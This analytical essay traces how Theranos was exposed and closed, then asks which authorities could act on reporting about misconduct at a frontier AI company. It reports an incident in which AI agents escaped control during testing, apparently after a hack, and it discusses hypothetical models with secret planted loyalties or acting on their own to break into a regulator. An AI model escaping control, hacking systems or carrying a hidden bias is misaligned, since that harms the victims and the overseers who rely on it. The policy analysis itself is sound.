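New York State forwarded Tyler Shultz's 2014 complaint to CMS, but the complaint had no visible result for eighteen months. A Walgreens spokesman told Fortune (2016) that Theranos had opened centres in 40 stores around Phoenix by September 2014.

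Nusca (2016), in *Theranos Practices ‘Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,’ Government Says*, reports that CMS had already inspected the lab in Newark, California, in December 2013 and cited several problems, which Theranos said it had swiftly addressed. But the inspectors may never have seen the Edison. The Journal later reported that Theranos had shown inspectors only its commercial machines and hidden its own, according to The Verge's *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*. Theranos pointed out in a statement that CMS had issued no finding on this allegation, which does not directly deny it.

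The FDA got further. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in August 2015 and spent three weeks, on and off, at two Theranos sites, Dark Daily reported. The Verge says this was the first time federal officials had inspected the company's own devices, almost two years after Theranos began testing the public. The FDA had its own reason to take an interest, because Theranos was asking it to approve its tests. It objected that the "nanotainer", the tiny tube that held blood from a finger prick, was a medical device it had never cleared. Theranos stopped using the tube for all but one test.

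So the company had largely given up finger-prick testing before the Journal's article questioned it, but hadn't told the public.

Cheung's complaint reached CMS in September. Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015) describes a former employee's allegation that managers told lab staff to keep testing patients on the company's devices despite doubts about their accuracy. Cheung later told jurors that she had filed a complaint with regulators, according to Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021).

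She spoke to Carreyrou at least two months before she filed her complaint, since she had already begun talking to him when David Boies's threatening letter reached her in June. In court she called speaking to Carreyrou her "final resort". It may have felt that way, although she had not yet tried the regulator. These facts don't show that Carreyrou suggested the complaint.

According to Carreyrou's book, the inspectors arrived in late September, within days of Cheung's letter. They returned in November, and CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, gives November 20 as the end of the visit. It calls the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey". A laboratory's certificate lasts two years, and CMS had last inspected Theranos's lab in December 2013, so the lab was due for an inspection at about that time even without a complaint. Cheung's letter probably affected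 what the inspectors looked for more than whether they came.

### Denials and further articles

On the evening of October 15, Holmes went on CNBC's *Mad Money* to answer the Journal. She said that "first they think you're crazy, then they fight you," and then you change the world. Six days later she spoke as planned at the Journal's technology conference in California, where she called its reporting false. She said Theranos had voluntarily withdrawn the nanotainer while it moved to the FDA's standards.

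By then the Journal had published a second article, on October 16, reporting that Theranos had withdrawn the tubes under pressure from the FDA. The FDA's inspection reports became public later that month, after The Arizona Republic and others requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In December the Journal reported on the devices Theranos had allegedly hidden from inspectors and on Cheung's complaint. It also reported that a second former employee had complained to the FDA that month about the study behind the company's herpes test. The first article may have encouraged that complaint.

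Holmes knew by then that the denials could not last long. CMS told her and Balwani in November that it intended to find immediate jeopardy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Opposition to Appellant's Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (2023). The public learned of the inspectors' findings from the Journal on January 24, 2016, one day before CMS sent its formal letter.

### What the inspectors found

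"Immediate jeopardy" is the regulator's most serious finding, for failures that have caused or are likely to cause serious harm to patients. Timothy Hamill, one of the experts Carreyrou had consulted, told Wired that such a letter was "one step down from 'we're shutting you down immediately!'" (quoted in Grant, *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*). Hamill added that any details were still conjecture.

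CMS based the finding on the lab's failures in hematology, which covers blood cells and clotting. One problem was poor quality control on a test of how long blood takes to clot, according to The Verge. The Edison could run only immunoassays, so the lab almost certainly ran its hematology tests on other companies' machines, though the finding is often taken as a verdict on the Edison.

The inspectors also found serious faults with the Edison. They saw from the lab's own records that the device had repeatedly failed quality checks in 2014 and 2015 and produced values outside the limits Theranos had set, while the company kept reporting patients' results. CMS also cited the lab for having no quality-control procedure for the device before May 15, 2014. Cheung left in April 2014, so throughout her time at Theranos she had run controls on the Edison while the lab, by the regulator's account, had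 no proper rules for judging the results.

Theranos replied on February 12 that it had run controls before May 2014. CMS accepted that, but the company still couldn't show how it had decided which results were acceptable. The agency rejected the whole response on March 18. Some of the exhibits Theranos cited weren't in the package, and its plan for preventing errors relied on an audit the company said it "may" carry out. CMS wrote that the response showed "a lack of understanding" of the law on laboratories.

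The plan also contained a lenient rule for withdrawing patients' results. Theranos proposed to void results from any period in which the coefficient of variation, a measure of how widely repeated readings of the same sample scatter around their average, exceeded 30 percent. At 29 percent, if the readings followed a bell curve, about a third of them would differ from the average by more than 29 percent. Theranos could still have let patients' results from that period stand.

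Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director Holmes hired to deal with CMS, reviewed a broader set of records than the inspectors had seen and concluded that the Edison was unsuitable for patients. To persuade Holmes, he showed her that the device had detected a prostate protein in women's blood, where it should have found none. She offered another explanation, which he thought implausible. Theranos nevertheless voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. At her trial, Holmes conceded that the CMS report vindicated the quality-control concerns Cheung and Shultz had brought to her in early 2014.

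The inspectors didn't confirm everything the insiders had said. Theranos noted that CMS had made no finding of "cheating" on proficiency tests, and no finding on the claim in Cheung's complaint that managers had ordered testing to continue. But unlike Carreyrou, who could only print what both sides told him, CMS could read the lab's records and demand a correction.

### Walgreens leaves and the labs close

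The March letter also proposed revoking the lab's licence and banning Holmes and Balwani from the blood-testing business for at least two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal health regulators seek to revoke license of Theranos blood-testing lab* (2016) reported the proposal in April, when the company was still hoping to change the agency's mind. Balwani left in May. CMS imposed the sanctions on July 7. They also included fines and a suspension of Medicare and Medicaid payments, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*.

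Walgreens had begun to lose patience long before the Journal's article. In August 2014 its executives wrote that they would not expand beyond the few dozen stores already offering the tests unless Theranos drew far less blood from veins. Two months later Holmes told an investment firm that she expected to be in 900 stores by the end of 2015. After the article appeared, Walgreens held back its expansion while it waited for answers about the technology, but it kept its Phoenix centres open for another eight months. It ended the partnership only after CMS had cited the lab and Theranos had begun voiding results, as Dark Daily recounts.

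Theranos still had a second lab, in Arizona. CMS finished inspecting it on September 29, 2016, and found deficiencies that led to more voided tests. Six days later, Theranos closed all its labs. The company said it had decided to do so before the inspection, according to Business Insider's *Inspectors found deficiencies at Theranos' Arizona lab*. That may well be true, since Theranos had lost its main retail partner by then.

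### How much the press caused

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit begins its account of the collapse with the "news reporting" of late 2015. But the appeal concerned other questions, so the judges had no need to compare causes. The article can't have brought the inspectors in, because they arrived before it was published.

Carreyrou's reporting could still have mattered before he published any of it. Cheung left Theranos in April 2014. She told jurors that she had tried to tell as many people as she could but hadn't gotten through. She wrote to CMS seventeen months after leaving, and within three months of receiving Boies's letter. A reporter who took her seriously and a company that tried to frighten her may well have helped her decide, though she might have gone to the regulator eventually anyway.

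The evidence for crediting the staff and the regulator is stronger. CMS inspected the same lab with the same powers in 2013 and 2015. In 2013 it found problems that Theranos could say it had fixed. In 2015, after an insider had told it about the Edison, it found problems that put patients in jeopardy. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2015 Theranos had two more years of bad records to find and the FDA had just inspected it. Still, it suggests that inspections are much more effective when someone has told the inspectors what is there.

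Complaints alone weren't enough either. Shultz complained to CMS in 2014, apparently without effect. He used an alias, which protected him but gave officials less reason to trust him and made it harder for them to ask him questions.

One could also argue that the company would have failed even without the Journal's articles. Its device didn't work well, its main customer was pulling back, and CMS was due to inspect it. In November 2013 it was spending up to $2 million a week and had $15 million in cash, enough for less than two months at that rate. Its revenue in 2014 was $150,000.

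Yet Theranos had survived that cash crisis by finding new investors. The SEC says the company raised more than $700 million through fraud (SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018)). At $2 million a week, that would last more than six years, though spending rose, so the money would have run out sooner. Theranos would probably have failed eventually, but a company can do a lot of harm in even two or three years, and more patients could have received false results in that time.

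The publicity's clearest effect was financial. One investor testified that he never had a real chance to sell his shares "once the cascade of negative publicity was unleashed". Investors who had heard only Holmes's version now had reason to ask questions, and she kept trying to reassure them. She dismissed the jeopardy finding on the *Today* show in April 2016 and soon told an investor that CMS was questioning the lab's process, not the accuracy of its tests.

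The press probably also helped start the criminal case. The Ninth Circuit says that the grand jury charged Holmes and Balwani after an investigation of two and a half years. The charges came in June 2018, so the investigation began at about the end of 2015, after the first article and before CMS's finding became public. This date is too approximate to prove that the article was the cause, and prosecutors may have known about the inspection. The inspectors had more influence than the press in Congress. Three senior House Democrats opened an inquiry in June 2016 in response to what the FDA and CMS had found, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation.

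Staff and regulators would probably have closed the Newark lab without the article, though perhaps later and with much less public notice. The Journal made it hard for investors, Walgreens and prosecutors to overlook what the inspectors found. It may also have given Cheung the confidence to call in the inspectors.

### Why Holmes stayed for so long

Holmes remained chief executive until June 2018, thirty-two months after the first article. Theranos shares didn't trade publicly, so investors couldn't sell them on the stock market the morning the article appeared, and the directors didn't have to answer for a fall in the share price. The directors also couldn't remove Holmes, because by Carreyrou's account her shares carried more than 99 percent of the votes.

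The CMS ban on running a laboratory still left Holmes free to run a company, and she turned to selling a machine instead. In August 2016, a month after the ban, she presented the miniLab, her unfinished successor to the Edison, at a scientific conference. Theranos eventually agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. Holmes could still raise money, and in December 2017 the investment firm Fortress agreed to lend Theranos up to $100 million, secured on the company's patents.

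Elizabeth Holmes lost control of Theranos in March 2018, when she settled the SEC's civil case by agreeing to pay a penalty and give up her majority of the votes. She remained chief executive for three more months, until she was criminally charged, and the company dissolved that September.

### Investors and patients in court

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with deceiving investors and patients. Most of the charges were for wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money by lying. Holmes's jury convicted her on four counts, all concerning investors, and acquitted her on the four patient counts it had to decide. It could not agree on three other investor counts.

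One patient had testified about a false positive HIV test, and another about a wrong result concerning her pregnancy. Such harm had made the Journal's story compelling, but it's harder to build a fraud case on. Holmes had met with investors and sent them documents, but she had no such dealings with the patients, so the jury would have had to connect her to advertisements and lab results that other people produced.

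Balwani's jury convicted him on all twelve counts, including those about defrauding patients, after hearing evidence that linked him to the inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertisements in Arizona. The difference between his verdict and Holmes's suggests that fraud against patients was easier to prove against the executive who ran the lab than against the chief executive.

Prosecutors said Holmes had lied to investors about seven subjects, including the accuracy of the tests and her secret use of other companies' machines, which the Journal had exposed. But the first article didn't cover some of the most damaging evidence at her trial. Holmes had put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on reports that Theranos had written, and investors had taken the reports for independent endorsements. She had also told one investor that Theranos had earned more than $200 million from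 the military and drug companies, when it had never earned more than $10 million from the two combined.

The judge let jurors use the CMS report to decide what Holmes knew and intended, but told them they couldn't convict her merely for breaking laboratory rules. He calculated her sentence from investors' losses, which he put at $120 million. He also ordered her and Balwani to repay $452 million to twelve investors, Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway.

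In April 2017 Theranos agreed with Arizona's attorney general to refund $4.65 million to people in the state who had bought its tests, or about $61 each.

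## Who would act on a story about a frontier AI company

CMS could close Theranos's lab because American law requires a federal certificate to test patients' samples, and CMS, which issues the certificates, can inspect a lab and revoke its certificate. A company needs no certificate to build or run a frontier model. If a newspaper reported that a chief executive was misusing one, several authorities could respond, but no American agency could enter the company, read its records and stop the work without first going to a judge, as CMS did at Theranos.

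| Authority | How it gets evidence | What it can do | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Reports that companies send in | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | State officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Reports that companies send in | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
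| State attorneys general, under older laws | Subpoenas | Ask a court for orders, penalties and a company's profits | Florida and California sued OpenAI in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Demands for documents and for access to models | Fine a company; have a model withdrawn from the European market | Powers began in August 2026 |
| SEC | Subpoenas | Sue for fraud; seek to bar executives from running listed companies | Charged Theranos and Holmes in 2018 |
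| Congress | Subpoenas and hearings | Pass laws; refer suspected crimes to prosecutors | A Senate inquiry after a 2025 story about Meta's chatbots |
| Justice Department | Search warrants and grand juries | Bring criminal charges | Charged Holmes and Balwani in 2018 |

### Laws written for frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

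Nothing in SB 53 lets an official enter a company, examine a model or suspend one. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers describe when they would shut a model down completely. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, as Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out.

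*Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's (2026) report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while government bodies check their claims. In the act, provisions that rely on companies are easier to find than provisions for checking what they claim.

Reporters will also learn less from California's files than they did from the FDA's inspection reports on Theranos. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' complaints from the state's public records law, on the ground that publishing them could threaten public safety. Starting in January 2027, the public will get only annual summaries of the incidents and complaints, with names removed.

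The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was an early test of the act. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what its models, including an unreleased one, could do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in that followed. Three of the act's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and each of those conditions was open to dispute.

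Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, later told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI published the details anyway. It then asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, so a similar break-in might go unreported there too. New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. But an office that depends on companies' own reports would learn about a chief executive's misconduct only if the company reported it.

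The EU AI Office is the closest equivalent to CMS. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand a company's technical documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

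These powers are four months old and apply to models on the European market. They may not cover an unreleased model on a server in San Francisco. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers everywhere to give such models more attention.

### What California did with older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in without using SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices and on public nuisance, the doctrine a city might use against a factory that pollutes the air. Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the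 attack began.

Bonta had served a subpoena on September 30. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. An attorney general can't walk through a company's offices as a lab inspector can, but these investigators got a number the public didn't have within four months of the break-in becoming public.

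OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of this.

The penalties may be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the OpenAI Foundation and one by its company, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the judge counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and an order changing how OpenAI works, which would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

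Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its rivals. He cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites a Politico article. A chief executive who hid a model from that committee might put the company in breach of the agreement.

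State attorneys general can also pursue a leader personally. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his reckless and willful conduct. The case does not involve secret use of a model, but a state could name a chief executive in a suit over a hidden loyalty in the same way.

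The fifty state attorneys general also make it harder for a company to win over everyone who might investigate it. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue over deceptive business practices, was reportedly examining OpenAI and other developers by the end of September. Meanwhile, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

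A company can fight demands for information by claiming trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Theranos's general counsel also cited trade secrets to Carreyrou, but she couldn't use them to keep CMS away from the lab's records.

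### Shareholders and Congress

Some frontier AI companies now answer to public shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, has since gone public in what the radio station WIXY described as Wall Street's biggest initial public offering. OpenAI decided in September to delay its listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and Anthropic was still private in mid-November.

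The SEC can sue private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for deceiving investors, as it sued Theranos. But a listed company also has to publish regular reports, which its chief executive must certify, and its shareholders can sell on the morning a story appears, which Theranos's investors could not do. In either case, the SEC would need to show that the company had misled investors about something that mattered to them. An executive's break-in at a regulator would probably matter, since the company could lose its government contracts over it, but a model slanted against one senator's bill might not.

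A congressional committee can compel almost anyone to testify under oath, including a company's executives, and can subpoena messages and usage logs. Lying to it is a crime. But it cannot fine a company or switch off a model, and the majority party usually controls the subpoenas. The three House Democrats who opened an inquiry into Theranos in 2016 were in the minority, so they could ask Holmes questions but not force her to answer.

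### Which of the three cases would be illegal

The covert-use case is plainly a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and taking information from it. An executive who tells a model to break into a regulator's email is as liable as one who hires a person to do it. The regulator, as the victim, could immediately give investigators its server records. They could use those records and any published newspaper reporting to ask a judge for a warrant to search the company's records.

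If the AI agent had decided on its own to break in, intent would be as hard for a prosecutor to prove as for a reporter. If federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue a company the administration favoured, California prosecutors could use the state's own computer crime law.

SB 53 would be of little help here. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and there is a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If an executive personally directed the theft of a few hundred emails, the theft would meet neither condition.

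The executives' other project, the campaign against the senator, is mostly legal. American companies may spend money to defeat a politician if they follow disclosure rules and don't coordinate with the politician's opponent. A reporter couldn't easily point to an election law that bars the executives from choosing their messages with a model nobody else has. A newspaper would have to distinguish the campaign from the crime, because readers might otherwise think both were illegal.

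A secret loyalty would probably be illegal, but someone would have to prove deception. In addition to any case for defrauding the buyer, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission could allege a deceptive practice. If the buyer were a federal agency, the government could recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act. All of these claims would be much harder to win if the company never promised neutrality, or if the government couldn't show that anyone planted the bias on purpose.

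The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires could help even in cases unrelated to catastrophes. A company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by people inside the company. If engineers secretly alter a model's training against the company's published procedure, the company has failed to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. The obvious defence is that the chief executive authorised the change. That defence would depend on whether the framework gives the chief executive that authority, so a reporter should read the framework before writing the story.

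The EU AI Office might be the best authority to take this case to, if the company sells the model in Europe. It could demand the training documents and test the model without first proving fraud. It could then seek the model's withdrawal, which no American agency can order.

The unlocked model is the hardest case for an authority to act on. No American statute forbids a chief executive from using a model that refuses nothing, and researchers use such models legitimately. In its complaint against OpenAI, California objects to the company's practice of removing safeguards from models during experiments, but the complaint also describes an attack on another company. A judge is much less likely to find that a private model is a public nuisance if it has hurt nobody.

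Three narrower rules might still apply. If the company's published framework states that it logs all internal use, secretly exempting someone from logging violates the framework and could cost the company up to $1 million. SEC rules have long required listed companies to disclose perks worth $10,000 or more to a top executive, and computing time for private projects could easily cost that much. An executive who uses company property for personal gain without telling the directors may also breach a duty to the company, and the directors or shareholders could sue.

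None of these rules addresses the real danger, but Theranos's inspectors didn't need a law against deceiving the public about a revolutionary device. Quality-control rules were enough. If a company promised complete logging in its framework, California would have a similarly modest rule to enforce.

### Wirecard, where the regulator turned on the reporters

A regulator can have all the powers it needs and use them against the wrong people. Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed companies, in September 2018. On January 30, 2019, the Financial Times reported suspicions within Wirecard that an executive in Asia had used forged contracts. Police in Singapore searched the company's offices there on February 8.

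On February 18, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded instead by banning investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and so profits when bad news comes out. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint accusing two Financial Times reporters and several short sellers of manipulating the market. Later that month Wirecard announced that an affiliate of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would invest €900 million.

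BaFin's suspicion was plausible. Traders could make a lot of money if a reporter told them when a damaging article would appear, and a regulator should investigate any sign of that. BaFin's mistake was to pursue the suspected leak much more vigorously than the suspected fraud. It also regarded Wirecard's parent company as a technology business and directly supervised only Wirecard's bank, so nobody at BaFin was responsible for examining the accounts the newspaper had questioned.

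An auditor, EY, ended the affair in June 2020 when it refused to approve Wirecard's accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25, nearly seventeen months after the January article. Prosecutors in Munich dropped their investigation of the reporters in September 2020, and BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial for fraud in December 2022 and has denied the charges.

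German officials had been proud of Wirecard, a rare domestic success in technology. Governments have stronger reasons to protect a frontier AI company, because they use its models and don't want to fall behind foreign rivals. An official might sincerely believe that a reporter with leaked logs was helping China, and investigate the leak before investigating the executive. If the company were listed, its lawyers could also accuse the reporters of market manipulation, as BaFin did in the Wirecard case. A newspaper can prepare for that by barring everyone on the story from trading the shares and by recording who knew the publication date.

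A newspaper can also offer its evidence to readers in several countries at once. In the Wirecard case, Singapore's police acted nine days after the first article, while BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, was preparing to defend the share price. If the American government sided with an AI company's chief executive, it would still not control the EU AI Office or California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

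### The Facebook Files, where nobody could remove the founder

The Wall Street Journal had far better documents about Facebook than Carreyrou had about Theranos. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussions, and on September 13, 2021, the Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on them. The documents showed that the company exempted millions of prominent users from some of its rules, and that its own researchers had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen complained to the SEC and, on October 5, testified to the Senate. Facebook replied that the articles took its research out of context.

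Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge. He held about 58 percent of the shareholders' votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. A founder who owns 13 percent of a company's shares can hold about 60 percent of the votes if each of his shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one (130 of every 217 votes). Other shareholders could complain or sell, but they couldn't outvote him.

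Holmes had even tighter control of Theranos, but lost it because regulators had rules they could use against her. Much of what Haugen revealed about Facebook, by contrast, was legal. No agency licensed social networks, and no law then required Facebook to act when its researchers found that a product upset teenagers. The company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the series began, but it was October 2023 before more than 40 states sued it over harm to young users.

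AIWI credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. This probably overstates her influence, since both governments had published drafts before the first article appeared. But she did testify to legislators in London and Brussels while they were working on the laws, and she plausibly made the final versions stricter. For a reporter, this success is slower than Carreyrou's, because new laws apply to what a company does next and seldom punish what it has already done.

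The same thing could easily happen with the unlocked model. A newspaper could publish the order that created it and a list of everyone the chief executive hid it from, and two years later there might be a good law but the same person still running the company.

### Customers, governments and investors

Theranos depended on one big retail partner, Walgreens, and couldn't sell many tests after Walgreens left. A leading AI company may have a billion users, and losing any one of them would barely affect it. Most use a chatbot for homework or recipes, and the chatbot would work the same for them if the chief executive had read a regulator's email. Patients who heard that Theranos's results were unreliable had a more personal reason to go elsewhere.

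Businesses that buy a model have more influence, particularly in the secret-loyalty case. If a bank learned that its model favoured one supplier, it would have to review every decision the model had influenced, and its lawyers would want to know who else had been misled. But by then the bank may have built dozens of systems around the model, and replacing it could take longer than the eight months Walgreens took to leave Theranos. Walgreens only had to close some counters in its stores.

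A government is potentially the most powerful customer. American agencies can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of fraud, before any trial, and can then bar it from new contracts, generally for up to three years. But they can also use their buying power for their own purposes. In January 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and a senior official warned that the company could be a "supply chain risk", according to AIWI's summary of anonymous disclosures. Conversely, the government might be lenient with an executive who gave it everything it asked for.

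Federal contracts could also weaken state law, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that ran a secret model under such a contract could at least argue that California had no authority to ask about it.

Investors in AI companies have much more to lose than investors in Theranos did. Someone with billions at stake has a strong reason to find out whether an allegation is true, and enough influence to demand the company's logs, but an equally strong reason to hope nobody else sees them. SoftBank's affiliate backed Wirecard after the Financial Times had published its suspicions, and SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors. Reporters shouldn't count on investors to act on a story just because they have the money and influence to.

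### Why AI companies may be easier to move

Press stories may well hurt AI companies more than they hurt Theranos. Theranos could replace a lab associate in a few weeks, but few people know how to train a frontier model, and if they quit, rivals would hire most of them immediately. Customers can leave too, since several companies sell models of similar quality. AI companies also need the public's permission for what they want to do next, which makes them sensitive to embarrassment even where no regulator has authority over them. Without that sensitivity, OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 would be hard to explain.

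Reporting has changed AI companies' practices several times, as with OpenAI's exit agreements. More recently, it changed the chatbot rules at Meta, whose founder had come through the Facebook Files without losing a vote. In August 2025, a Reuters reporter asked Meta about leaked rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and the company removed those passages before the article appeared. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and that a Senate investigation followed.

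Zuckerberg's voting shares made no difference, because nobody needed to outvote him. Meta couldn't defend the rule once parents could read it, and it lost very little by deleting it. A chief executive would find it much harder to give up a secret loyalty that had taken months to build, or to confess to a crime. In the unlocked-model case, though, embarrassment might work better than any statute, because the directors could end the exemption and restore the logs in an afternoon, and after a front-page story they would have trouble explaining why they hadn't.

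Employees could force hesitant directors to act, but might instead defend the leader accused in the story. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated. Many also owned equity that they would soon have a chance to sell, at a price that depended on the company staying intact. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.
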